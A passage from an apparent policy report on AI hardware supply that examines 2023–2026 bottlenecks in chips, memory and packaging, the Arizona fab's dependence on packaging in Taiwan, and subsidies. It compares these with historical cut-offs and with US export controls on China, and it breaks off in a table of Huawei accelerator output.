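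CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes packaging as a binding constraint in 2023 and electricity for data centers as the most common one in 2024 and 2025. By 2026, wafers and memory had become the tightest limits. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January that the bottleneck was the company's wafer supply, and a Broadcom manager also blamed TSMC's capacity in March. The same month, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the problem was memory.

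Wafers ran short even though AI used only an eighth of them, because accelerators compete for particular production lines. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, which make the newest accelerators, ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and around 100 percent by the end of the year, and at times higher because the company postponed maintenance. TSMC also reserves some capacity for customers with steady demand, such as Apple, and long-term contracts tie up much of the rest, so AI companies can't get those wafers by offering to pay more.

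Memory production is harder to expand than it looks from the HBM figures alone. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so each increase in HBM greatly reduces the supply for phones and computers. The head of SK Hynix said the shortage could last until 2030.

Packaging remained a problem. CNAS cites a description of it as "tight but easing", but also reports that a shortage of CoWoS packaging led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. In June, the analyst Handel Jones estimated in a New York Times article, quoted by Parekh in *AI*, that CoWoS output was about 30 percent short of demand. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that leading-edge wafers and packaging were both still tight. By mid-2026 supplies were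 tight throughout the chain, and a company's contracts largely determined which shortage it felt first.

A new logic fab would have been nearly useless to AI in 2025 but valuable in 2026. CNAS estimates that a fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, while the bottleneck moved from packaging to power to chips in about three years. Officials responding to a shock therefore can't know which step will be the bottleneck when the plants they fund open. They can improve their odds of relieving it by funding memory and packaging as well as logic.

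CNAS also traces part of the 2026 shortage to 2021, when customers placed duplicate orders to secure chips. Manufacturers expanded to fill those orders, but real demand turned out to be lower. The losses made chipmakers cautious, and TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though the release of ChatGPT had set off a rush for accelerators. This is direct evidence against a long-run gain, since it suggests that a chip supply shock left AI with less hardware a few years later. It isn't conclusive, because memory makers had been through such cycles for decades and might have held back anyway, and AI demand exceeded many chipmakers' forecasts. Still, the sequence fits the theory of gluts, and it reduced investment in memory, which AI companies needed most.

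### Ten thousand wafers a month in Arizona

Suppose TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 20,000 wafers a month, as the company planned in 2020, and uses half of them for accelerators. Half may be too high, because Apple's 100 million chips a year would take up about 14,500 of those wafers a month if the chips average 100 square millimeters and 90 percent of them work.

Suppose also that all the accelerators are Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which the fab does make in volume. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, each GPU combines eight stacks of HBM with two processor dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

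| Step | Assumption | Monthly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for accelerators | Half of 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Processor dies | 60 fit on a wafer | 600,000 |
| Working dies | 70% yield | 420,000 |
| Pairs of dies | Two per GPU | 210,000 |
| Memory needed | Eight stacks per GPU | 1.7 million stacks |
| Packaging needed | 1.35 CoWoS wafers per logic wafer | 13,500 CoWoS wafers |
| Finished GPUs | 95% survive packaging | About 200,000 |

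The 60 dies per wafer follow from the size of the die and the waste around the wafer's edge. The packaging ratio comes from Epoch AI's totals for 2025, when the four designers used about 540,000 CoWoS wafers and 400,000 logic wafers. Both yields are guesses. A die yield of 50 percent would give about 143,000 GPUs a month, and 90 percent would give about 257,000. Hawkins (2024), in *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan’s in win for U.S. push*, reported that the Arizona fab's early yields were better than Taiwan's, so there is no obvious reason to assume a lower yield in Arizona.

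At 200,000 a month, the fab would supply 2.4 million GPUs a year. On the same assumptions, the four designers could have made about 8 million Blackwells from all their 2025 wafers. Half of one fab would thus equal 30 percent of world sales in 2025, measured in Blackwells. That is a large contribution for a single building, but it equals only about three and a half months of growth at the recent pace. If the fab kept making the same GPU, it would account for only about 12 percent of the computing power sold a year later.

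Packaging these GPUs would also take 13,500 CoWoS wafers a month, about a fifth of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025. Their memory would cost about $8.5 billion a year at 2025 average prices, or 27 percent of that year's world supply. If other chips already use all the packaging capacity, the Arizona GPUs displace GPUs whose processors are made in Taiwan, and the world gains no GPUs. If there is room for another 5,000 CoWoS wafers a month, the world gains about 74,000 GPUs instead of 200,000. It gains all 200,000 only if processors are the scarcest component and TSMC would not otherwise have made the same wafers in Taiwan.

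### Arizona's wafers go to Taiwan for packaging

All of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity is in Taiwan. The company sends every chip it makes in the United States there for packaging, according to Webull's summary of a spring 2026 CNBC report, and Tom's Hardware reported the same a few months later. A Blackwell die made in Phoenix travels about 7,000 miles to be packaged into a GPU, then crosses the Pacific again.

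*紐時：美國依賴台積電更甚以往 先進封裝成AI競爭關鍵* (2026), published on June 27 by CNA, Taiwan's national news agency, summarizes the New York Times article that quoted Jones. The article's main finding is that advanced packaging has made the United States more reliant on Taiwan than ever. Jones put TSMC's share of the advanced packaging business at about 95 percent.

Local packaging is on the way, but it will arrive years after the first fab:

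- Amkor, an American packaging company, broke ground on a campus in Peoria, Arizona, in October 2025 and plans to start production in early 2028. It has about $400 million in CHIPS Act funding and has signed Apple and Nvidia as its first customers.
- SK Hynix plans to start mass production at an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in the second half of 2028.
- TSMC plans to open its own packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, according to Brown (2026), in *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*. An earlier report, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks U.S. Packaging Plants for 2H26 Construction, 2028 Production* (2025), had given 2028.

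By December 2026, TSMC had begun early construction work on its plant but had not said which chips it would package there, according to GeekRadar. Amkor's plans have grown faster. In June it signed a ten-year agreement to package chips for TSMC (TrendForce, *TSMC, Amkor Sign 10-Year Arizona Advanced Packaging Pact*, 2026), and by September it had raised its planned investment from $7 billion to about $12 billion (Evertiq, *Amkor expands Arizona campus to $12 billion investment*, 2026).

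If China blockaded Taiwan in 2027, the Arizona fab could keep running, but the 10,000 wafers a month in the example would produce no finished GPUs by the usual route. TSMC could store the dies until the blockade ended or Amkor's plant opened, but AI companies couldn't use them until they were packaged. Other parts would also run short, because Taiwan supplies some of Micron's HBM and many of the substrates on which manufacturers mount the finished package.

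Intel is the most likely substitute. It already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, mainly for its own products, and Google has reportedly booked it to package more than three million TPUs in 2028. A company that switched to Intel in an emergency would first have to adapt its chips, and designing the layer that connects the dies can take months.

Packaging is easier to expand than chipmaking. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold, from around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to around 70,000 at the end of 2025. If Amkor keeps to its schedule, its first plant will take a little over two years from groundbreaking to production, about half as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab took from announcement to production. But expansion in Taiwan benefited from experienced suppliers nearby. Domino Theory's *Advanced packaging is the latest AI bottleneck* says that technical complexity and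 cultural differences have made Taiwan's packaging industry hard to reproduce abroad, and that fewer companies can do the work as packages get larger.

This makes packaging a good use of subsidies meant to protect against a blockade. The Commerce Department put far more money into leading-edge logic than into packaging, so the United States got the fab long before the packaging plants that would make it useful in an emergency.

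### Lithography machines and clean rooms

ASML's output of EUV machines also caps the number of new leading-edge fabs. Suppose, using invented numbers, ASML can deliver 60 machines next year and each new fab needs 15. That is enough for four fabs. Without subsidies, chipmakers might build three in Taiwan and one in Arizona. With American subsidies, they might build two in each place, but the total would still be four. Some of the public money might end up with ASML, because subsidized chipmakers could bid more for the same machines.

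The limit is less rigid for AI than for chips in general. Moving another 12 percent of leading-edge wafers from phones and computers to accelerators would have doubled the supply of AI processors in 2025 without any extra machines. Chipmakers can also get more output from their existing machines, as TSMC did when it postponed maintenance. Brown reports that TSMC intends to keep improving its existing processes before it adopts ASML's next generation of machines, high-NA EUV.

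EUV machines don't seem to have been the tightest constraint in 2026 either. CNAS says logic and memory production has been slow to respond largely because new clean rooms, the nearly dust-free halls where chips are made, take years to build. CNAS doesn't single out lithography in its review of bottlenecks.

The effect of subsidies depends on whether clean rooms or machines limit production. If chipmakers can get machines but have nowhere to put them, a government that pays for a clean room raises the world's chipmaking capacity. If machines are the limit, the new clean room stands empty or takes equipment from another fab. As chipmakers finish the clean rooms they are building now, the limit could shift to ASML's supply of machines.

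Over a year or two, then, subsidies probably affect where leading-edge capacity goes more than how much of it exists. Over a longer period they might raise the total, if ASML and its suppliers expect the orders to last and expand production to meet them. Subsidies that governments adopt in a panic and may soon withdraw give ASML little reason to expand. A blockade would also put the machines already installed in Taiwan out of reach, and one year of ASML's production could replace only part of the stock that TSMC has built up over many years.

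Governments could prepare for a shock by paying for clean rooms and leaving them empty. This would be fairly cheap, since equipment makes up most of the cost of a fab. After a shock, chipmakers could install whatever machines ASML was able to deliver, without first spending years on construction.

### Does the chip tax credit subsidize AI?

Some critics of AI subsidies believe that the CHIPS Act already speeds up AI. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (2026), Michel, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the act's 35 percent tax credit for chip factories (Section 48D) a data center subsidy. Michel argues that letting the credit expire on schedule is the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidizing the AI build-out. But in *Not All Data Center Tax Breaks Are Subsidies* (2026), Michel argues that rules open to all businesses, such as sales tax exemptions for business inputs, are not subsidies.

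The law grants the credit for investment in factories, so data center owners don't receive it (text reproduced in Athena Tax's *§48D — Advanced manufacturing investment credit*). AI companies benefit only if the credit makes accelerators cheaper or more plentiful.

The credit can't make GPUs much cheaper. In the earlier example of a $20 billion fab, construction cost about $6,500 per wafer. The credit would cut that by about $2,300, and since each wafer yields about 20 GPUs, the saving is around $115 per GPU. By the same rough estimate, the memory in each GPU costs about $3,500. Credits for American memory and packaging plants could increase the saving, but those plants haven't opened yet. And while chips are scarce, TSMC has little reason to pass on the saving, because buyers will pay the full price anyway.

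The credit could still increase the supply of accelerators by leading chipmakers to build fabs they would not otherwise have built anywhere. Michel's complaint and the argument for a long-run gain both assume that the subsidies give AI more hardware. Whether they do depends on which production step is scarcest and on how many fabs the credit only relocates.

Congress has heard more from people who want to keep the credit. Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension expansion* reports that leaders of the Senate Finance Committee called for an extension. *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, asks Congress to cover chip design as well. That might help American designers, but it would do little to increase the supply of AI hardware while designers are waiting for wafers.

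OpenAI went further in October 2025, when it asked the White House to extend the credit to AI data centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025), an opinion article, objects that the request covered everything from data centers to steel for grid equipment. When power was the main constraint, the credit might have led to more working accelerators by paying for some of the missing equipment. In 2026, it would mostly have helped buyers bid against each other for the same chips. Higher bids give chipmakers a reason to expand, but AI companies were already bidding very high without the credit.

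Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that the tax code also favors data centers by subsidizing the corporate borrowing that pays for many of them. But political support for AI subsidies is weakening. Pomerleau (2026), in *Does the Federal Tax Code Single Out AI for Special Treatment?*, observes that public opinion has turned sharply against AI and data centers. After a future shock, a subsidy that voters saw as help for AI companies might be harder to pass than the 2022 subsidy, which supporters could present as help for carmakers.

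### Public money for computing

The Commerce Department has started to direct CHIPS Act money toward AI computing. In the summer of 2026, it signed letters of intent with seven companies for $874 million (Cytera, 2026, *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*). GlobalFoundries could get up to $300 million to develop optical links that move data between chips. Kepler could get up to $245 million for a new kind of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for equipment to stack and connect chips.

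Cytera welcomes the change, arguing that the United States will never make all its own chips and should concentrate on critical bottlenecks. Memory and packaging are sensible targets by the scarcest-step test. But the proposed awards are for technology still in development, so they will not relieve the current shortages. They also total $874 million, about 0.1% of the nearly $700 billion that five large technology companies planned to invest in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure.

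Washington spends even less on computing power. The National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing, received $30 million to continue through fiscal year 2026. CNAS calculates that private companies are investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar the program received, and wants Congress to expand it so that high prices don't shut researchers out. A larger program would change who gets to use AI compute, but it would not noticeably increase the total amount while chips are scarce.

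Other governments have larger plans. In 2025 the European Commission proposed raising €20 billion in public and private money for up to five "AI gigafactories", which are data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. All five would need about 500,000 chips, or two and a half months of output from the fab in the Arizona example. Canada's government set aside C$2 billion for domestic computing in its 2024 budget. These governments are buying accelerators from the same few suppliers as everyone else, so their orders add to world capacity only if chipmakers build more in response. Orders for a few hundred thousand chips are unlikely to lead to that when demand already exceeds supply.

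Supply risk is a more common reason for funding chip factories than for funding computers. The Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* defends the American expansion, including TSMC's packaging plant, as a way to reduce strategic dependence, though it also credits the threat of tariffs for the January 2026 agreement with Taiwan. The case for the National AI Research Resource is about the cost of access to computing. Europe and Canada do worry about dependence, but mainly on foreign companies that control computing. A European data center full of Nvidia chips is no less exposed to a blockade of Taiwan when it needs replacements.

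CNAS warns that allied governments could all subsidize the same bottlenecks and neglect less visible inputs. It suggests they coordinate through Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip supply chains. If every government responded to a blockade by paying for logic fabs, L would rise in several countries while memory or packaging still limited the number of accelerators.

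## Earlier cut-offs: when emergency capacity lasted and when it did not

No country has yet lost access to Taiwan's chips, but some countries that lost other imports they depended on built substitutes. In the best-studied case, France lost much of its access to British cotton yarn during the Napoleonic Wars, and some regions lost far more than others.

### Cotton spinning under Napoleon's blockade

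Around 1800, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London. The French had the designs for Britain's spinning machines, which their government had employed industrial spies to get. But much of the knowledge was in the heads of skilled textile workers, and Britain banned them from emigrating.

War disrupted trade from 1803, and in 1806 Napoleon closed the Continent's ports to British goods. Smugglers found ways around the blockade, mostly in the south, where Britain controlled Gibraltar and Malta. British yarn still reached southern France by routes much like the old ones, but yarn for the north had to take long detours. In effect, the war gave spinners in northern France strong protection from British competition and those in the south very little.

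Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used this difference to measure what temporary protection does. Juhász (2015), an earlier draft of the same paper, sets out the method in detail. Shipping records show which ports British traders used before and during the war. From these, Juhász calculated the cheapest route from London to each French department, or administrative district, counting a kilometer at sea as 0.15 kilometers on land. The average distance rose from the equivalent of 379 kilometers to 1,055. The main equation is a difference-in-differences comparison, like the one Erten and colleagues used for chip jobs:

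Sᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + γ · ln Dᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Sᵢₜ is the number of mechanized spindles per thousand inhabitants in department i in year t (1803 or 1812), and Dᵢₜ is the effective distance to London. The other terms serve the same purpose as in that study, with δₜ accounting for changes common to all departments. The estimate of γ is about 33, so a department whose effective distance doubled gained about 23 more spindles per thousand people (33 × ln 2) than one whose distance stayed the same.

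Capacity across the French Empire rose from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million. The center of the industry moved from the area around Lyon to the Channel coast, and modern spinning firms near the Spanish border went bankrupt.

War changes many things at once, so Juhász checked for other explanations. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which depended less on trade with Britain, did not shift in the same way. The better-protected departments also had not been clearly ahead before the war, after adjusting for their access to large towns.

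The effect outlasted the blockade. Each extra spindle that a department had gained from protection by 1812 led to two or three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Sunk costs can't explain this, because early spinning machines were cheap and wore out in about ten years. Learning is a more likely explanation, since firms in departments with more spinning in 1812 produced more per worker in 1840. Protected departments also had higher industrial output per person in 1860, but by 1896 the difference was no longer detectable.

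The long-run figures are less certain than the wartime ones because the statistical link they rely on is fairly weak. France and Britain also put up tariffs after the war, so French spinners never faced unrestricted British competition. But they did begin to export, and cotton goods made up 7.5 percent of French exports by 1828.

The comparison between departments can't show how much the blockade raised the French total, because δₜ removes any change that the whole country shared. The number of spindles in France roughly tripled between 1812 and 1840 and reached almost five times its 1812 level by 1887, so the protected departments roughly kept the share they had gained. The evidence of a national gain is weaker. As late as 1850, France and Belgium had more cotton spinning than other countries on the Continent. The study does not estimate whether the world spun more yarn.

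French spinners also expanded without much help from the state. Napoleon disliked cotton because it had to be imported, taxed it heavily, and offered a million francs for a machine that could spin flax instead. High yarn prices were enough to attract new firms, but a spinning jenny originally cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages, while a fab costs around $20 billion. The disruption to French trade also lasted a decade.

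### Is the United States behind in chipmaking?

Juhász has warned against using the study to justify protection in rich countries. "Infant-industry arguments really only work for countries not at the technology frontier," Juhász told Smith (2018) in *Testing the infant-industry argument*, an American Economic Association article. American steelmakers, for example, have already had ample time to learn how to make steel.

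The United States is at the frontier in chip design but not in chip manufacturing. Even TSMC's working fab in Arizona uses an older process than the company's newest fabs in Taiwan. In manufacturing, the United States looks more like France in 1803 than like Britain.

But the Arizona fabs belong to TSMC, the industry's leader. TSMC sent experienced staff to Phoenix, whereas Britain kept its spinners at home, so the American fabs don't need years of protection to develop techniques already used in Taiwan. Intel is closer to the French spinners, because a blockade would remove its strongest competitor and bring it customers it has struggled to attract. Yet Intel also resembles the steelmakers, because it once led the industry and has had decades to build up know-how, so lack of opportunity is at most part of its problem.

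French spinners also caught up by using machines that already existed. A country that did the same in chips would gain a second source of supply, but AI developers want chips made with the newest processes, which keep changing.

### Synthetic rubber after 1941

In early 1942 Japan captured Singapore and then most of Southeast Asia's rubber plantations, cutting off 97 percent of the US supply of natural rubber. Officials had foreseen the danger but had not prepared for it, and Field (2026), in *The World War II US Rubber Famine*, puts much of the blame on Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending. In February 1941 Jones canceled a plan to build synthetic rubber plants because he wanted to avoid wasting public money. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, nobody had started building a plant to make butadiene, the main ingredient in synthetic rubber.

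The government then spent about $700 million on 51 plants and hired private companies to run them. Much of the know-how already existed. Solo (1959) explains in *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the US Senate, that Germany was making tires from synthetic rubber before the war and that Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American rights to the German processes.

According to the Polymer Science Learning Center, output of the main type of synthetic rubber rose from 3,721 tons in 1942 to 182,259 in 1943 and 756,042 in 1945. The 1945 output was nearly as much as all the natural rubber the United States used in 1941. But the plants were late for 1943, the year planners had expected to be decisive. Total synthetic rubber output that year was 217,235 tons, against a goal of 596,000.

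The delays were mainly at plants that made butadiene from petroleum. These plants used untested processes and competed with aviation fuel production for materials and equipment. The simpler plants that made butadiene from alcohol supplied more than four-fifths of it in 1943 and later ran at about twice their rated capacity. After the war, however, the industry relied mainly on petroleum rather than alcohol, because it was cheaper.

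Another part of the response produced almost no rubber. In March 1942 Congress paid for farms to grow guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. Guayule takes four years to mature, and farmers plowed most of it under before it could yield much.

Much the same nearly happened to the synthetic rubber plants. Natural rubber production was back at its prewar level by 1948, according to UNIDO, the United Nations industrial agency. The government sold its less efficient plants for scrap or for conversion to other products, and it couldn't find enough buyers for the rest. American use of synthetic rubber fell to 414,000 tons in 1949, according to Meegama's *The Influence of Price Factors in the Competition*. Capacity at the end of the war had been 1.1 million tons.

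Then the Korean War began. The price of natural rubber rose from 17.6 cents a pound in 1949 to 60.9 cents in 1951, while synthetic rubber cost 25 cents. By 1952, ten years after the shock, Americans were using 807,000 tons of synthetic rubber, or 64 percent of all new rubber. Synthetic rubber's share dipped when natural rubber became cheaper but stayed above half.

Private companies bought the plants in 1955. According to Time, 27 of them had cost $500 million but had a book value of $160 million. Meegama argues that the easy terms of sale let the new owners charge less than they could have if they had paid for the industry's early development. In 1995 the United States was still the world's largest producer, with about 26 percent of output, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission.

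Synthetic rubber is the strongest precedent for a long-run gain, though the industry would probably have developed eventually without the war. Standard Oil was already trying to persuade tire companies to use synthetic rubber in 1938. A better-prepared government might have delayed the industry by stockpiling natural rubber, which would have protected the country for less money without creating a new industry. Field estimates that a stockpile large enough to replace all the wartime synthetic rubber would have cost about $780 million, compared with more than $2.1 billion to build and run the plants.

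### Synthetic fuels after the oil shocks

After oil prices jumped in 1973 and again in 1979, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in June 1980 to support plants that made oil and gas from coal, shale and other sources. According to Resources' *Whither Synfuels*, the corporation could offer price guarantees, promises to buy the fuel, and loans. The goal was at least 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* puts the government's commitment at $88 billion.

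Resources' *Synfuels* reports that companies were building only two major plants at the start of 1983. One, in North Dakota, would turn coal into gas equal to 22,000 barrels of oil a day, and the other, in Colorado, would extract 10,000 barrels a day from shale. Both had received government help before the corporation existed. In February, the Congressional Research Service (1983) wrote that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement.

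The corporation itself had done less. *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development* reported that it had contracts for two projects, which together would produce 9,500 barrels a day, under 2 percent of the 1987 goal. The corporation was then planning to support about a dozen projects, but those would have produced only 132,000 barrels a day.

Oil had cost more than $35 a barrel in the early 1980s, and in 1986 it briefly fell below $15. Companies canceled or postponed one synthetic fuel project after another. President Reagan, whose administration opposed further funding, signed a law in December 1985 that abolished the U.S. Synthetic Fuels Corporation the following April.

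The North Dakota plant survived, but its original owners defaulted on about $1.5 billion of federally backed debt in 1985. The government took over the plant and sold it to an electricity cooperative in 1988. The new owner could keep the plant running because it did not have to recover the full construction cost. The Colorado shale plant closed in 1991.

Resources' *The Death of Synfuels* partly blames the program's production targets and argues that it should have aimed to learn about the technology instead. That might have been a better use of the money, but it would have produced even less fuel. Timing is a greater problem for the hope that a chip shock would leave more capacity behind, because the high prices ended before most of the synfuel plants got beyond planning.

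### Rare earths after 2010

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into powerful magnets for motors and electronics. In 2010 China mined nearly all of the world's supply and cut its export quotas by about 40 percent. That September, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard ships, deliveries to Japan stopped for about two months. China denied that it had imposed an embargo. The prices of some rare earths rose roughly tenfold by mid-2011.

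Japan's government set aside ¥100 billion to find other suppliers, recycle more and use less. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz agreed to provide $250 million to Lynas, an Australian mining company. Its refinery in Malaysia began production in early 2013, about two and a half years after the cut-off.

By then prices had collapsed. Lynas survived partly because its Japanese lenders gave it more time to repay. The American company Molycorp, which had reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California, had no lender willing to wait as long and went bankrupt in 2015. New owners restarted the mine a few years later but sent its ore concentrate to China for processing.

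By US Geological Survey estimates, mines outside China produced about 3,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2010 and about 100,000 in 2020, when China's share of world output was 58 percent. The increase overstates how far other countries had reduced their dependence on China, because about 30,000 tonnes of the 2020 total came from Myanmar, whose ore mostly went to China, and China still did nearly 90 percent of the world's refining. When China restricted exports again in 2025, the US government bought a stake in the owner of the Mountain Pass mine and guaranteed it a minimum price.

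The world had more mines by the end of the decade, but companies would have opened some of them anyway to meet growing demand for magnets. Refining, where China had the most power, changed much less. The same could happen with chips if governments built new fabs but left packaging in Taiwan.

### South Korean chip materials after 2019

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan tightened controls on exports of three materials to South Korea. They were hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers; photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, used in displays. Japan supplied more than 90 percent of Korea's imports of photoresists and fluorinated polyimide, and about 44 percent of its hydrogen fluoride.

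Japan's export controls on Korea were more a threat than a cut-off. Exporters needed a license for each contract, and approval could take three months, but Japan continued to issue licenses and Korea's fabs kept running. The Korean government still promised 7.8 trillion won (about $6.5 billion) over seven years for research on materials, parts and equipment.

Hydrogen fluoride was the quickest success. Korean companies already made it in some forms, and Samsung and SK Hynix had strong reasons to test local supplies quickly. Within about a year, Soulbrain and SK Materials were producing high-purity versions. Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80 percent between 2018 and 2020.

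Photoresists were harder to replace. Samsung turned to a partly Japanese-owned supplier in Belgium, and the American company DuPont agreed to produce them in Korea. A Korean firm, Dongjin Semichem, later developed a photoresist for EUV lithography, but Japan remained the main source. Japan lifted the special controls in March 2023.

It's too early to know what will remain after ten years. So far the program has made Korean chipmakers less vulnerable to supply cut-offs, but it hasn't clearly increased the world's supply of chips. Much of the new hydrogen fluoride replaced Japanese sales, and the materials had not been limiting chip production before the dispute.

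### Why some capacity lasted

| Case | How long the threat lasted | Demand afterward | Cost compared with imports | Know-how at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | Over three years, then another war in 1950 | Grew with the car industry | Competitive, after public support | Available from Germany and American companies |
| Synthetic fuels | A few years of high prices | Held up, but ordinary oil met it | Far too high | Partly untested |
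| Rare earths | Two months for the cut-off, about two years for high prices | Grew | Usually higher than China's | Concentrated in China |
| Korean chip materials | Nearly four years | Grew with chipmaking | Acceptable to large local buyers | Good for hydrogen fluoride, weak for photoresists |

Cost explains more of these outcomes than demand does. People kept buying oil in the 1980s but had no reason to buy a more expensive version. Synthetic rubber was cheap enough to survive, but it lost ground in the late 1940s and regained it only when another war raised the price of natural rubber. American-made chips also cost more than Taiwanese ones, so fabs built after a blockade might not survive without continuing support or a lasting fear of another blockade.

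A plant's debt also affects whether it survives. The rubber plants and the North Dakota gas plant kept running under owners who had paid much less than the plants cost to build. A fab could outlast its first owner in the same way, though it would still need new equipment to stay at the leading edge.

A short blockade could frighten governments but end too soon to keep buyers interested in new suppliers. That happened with rare earths. After prices fell, most customers returned to the cheapest supplier, and dependence on China continued. Japan's support for Lynas lasted because the lenders were willing to accept poor returns in exchange for security. A chip program would probably need similar commitments, ideally signed while the shortage was still severe.

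AI chips look more like rubber than synthetic fuels in terms of demand and know-how, because accelerators are scarce and several companies know how to run advanced fabs. But any fabs that companies would have built to meet this demand even without a shock belong in the baseline.

### Remembered successes and gains for the world

These cases are not a random sample. People still discuss synthetic rubber partly because the industry survived, and few remember guayule. Manila hemp and tin also ran short during the war, but people rarely cite them as precedents for the CHIPS Act. Even within the American war effort, rubber seems to have been unusual. Field argues in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that little of what manufacturers learned from making military equipment had lasting benefits, because most of it applied only to products they soon stopped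 making. A fair estimate of how likely emergency capacity is to last would have to include all the programs that left nothing behind.

A country can also succeed in building its own industry without increasing world production. Korean hydrogen fluoride displaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride, and the blockade study can't show whether French yarn added to world production or replaced British yarn. Synthetic rubber is the best evidence of a world gain, because it was made from different raw materials than plantation rubber and the plantations recovered. A fab in Arizona makes the same product as a fab in Taiwan, so its output is less likely to add fully to the world total.

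Even the successful rubber program left a large loss to make up. American consumption fell from about 781,000 tons in 1941 to 394,000 in 1942, then recovered to 489,000 in 1943 and 711,000 in 1944. From 1942 to 1944, the country used about 750,000 tons less than it would have at the 1941 level. If consumption in 1945 and 1946 matched 1941, higher consumption afterward would have made up the loss in 1949, seven years after the shock. This calculation assumes that consumption would otherwise have stayed constant. The baseline for AI hardware is rising fast, so catching up would be much harder.

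## China under export controls: a cut-off still under way

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the best AI accelerators and the machines for making them. Washington has changed the controls many times, but they are still in force. The Chinese government has spent heavily on replacements for the restricted products. This is the closest current test of whether a country that loses access to AI hardware ends up with more of it.

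### Four years of controls

The table combines the steps in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) with later changes.

| Date | US measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 accelerators and advanced chipmaking equipment; Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800; Nvidia designs the much weaker H20 |
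| December 2024 | Restricts HBM and more equipment |
| April 2025 | Requires a license for the H20 |
| August 2025 | Licenses the H20 in return for 15 percent of the proceeds |
| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case licenses for the stronger H200, with a 25 percent tariff |
| November 2026 | Limits remote use of American chips through data centers in other countries |

The January 2026 change, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), could have ended much of the shortage. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to Introl's *The H200 Paradox*, but Beijing held back the imports. In July a US official told Congress that very few had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first deliveries came in August,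 under Chinese import licenses. Each buyer could get up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

By mid-November an estimated 600,000 chips were in Hong Kong waiting to be shipped (EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026)). On November 16 the Commerce Department issued the rule on remote use (CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026)). The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

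The cut-off that Washington began is therefore now partly Chinese protectionism. A government that has paid for replacements has a reason to keep foreign chips out once they are available again, which could help capacity built during a shock survive.

### Bigger funds and captive customers

In 2014, before the export controls, China set a goal of leading the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030 and created a national investment fund of about 139 billion yuan. A second fund of about 204 billion yuan followed in 2019. A third, created in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), according to *Intelligence Portal* (2026), a website about China's chip industry.

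The third fund is about as large as the first two combined, and larger than the $39 billion the CHIPS Act provided for factories and equipment. The Chinese fund buys shares that it can later sell, while most CHIPS Act awards were grants, so the two sums are not fully comparable. Chinese local governments also fund chipmakers with their own money.

The Chinese government gives equipment makers customers as well as capital. Reuters reported in December 2025 that it was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of accelerators, has launched an equipment business called SiCarrier, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

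Chinese fabs needed local equipment less before the controls. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024, the Congressional Research Service reports. These figures leave out equipment that American companies sold to China through other countries.

### What China makes in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It reached this figure by adding up the memory Huawei could get from each source.

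| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, slower than HBM |
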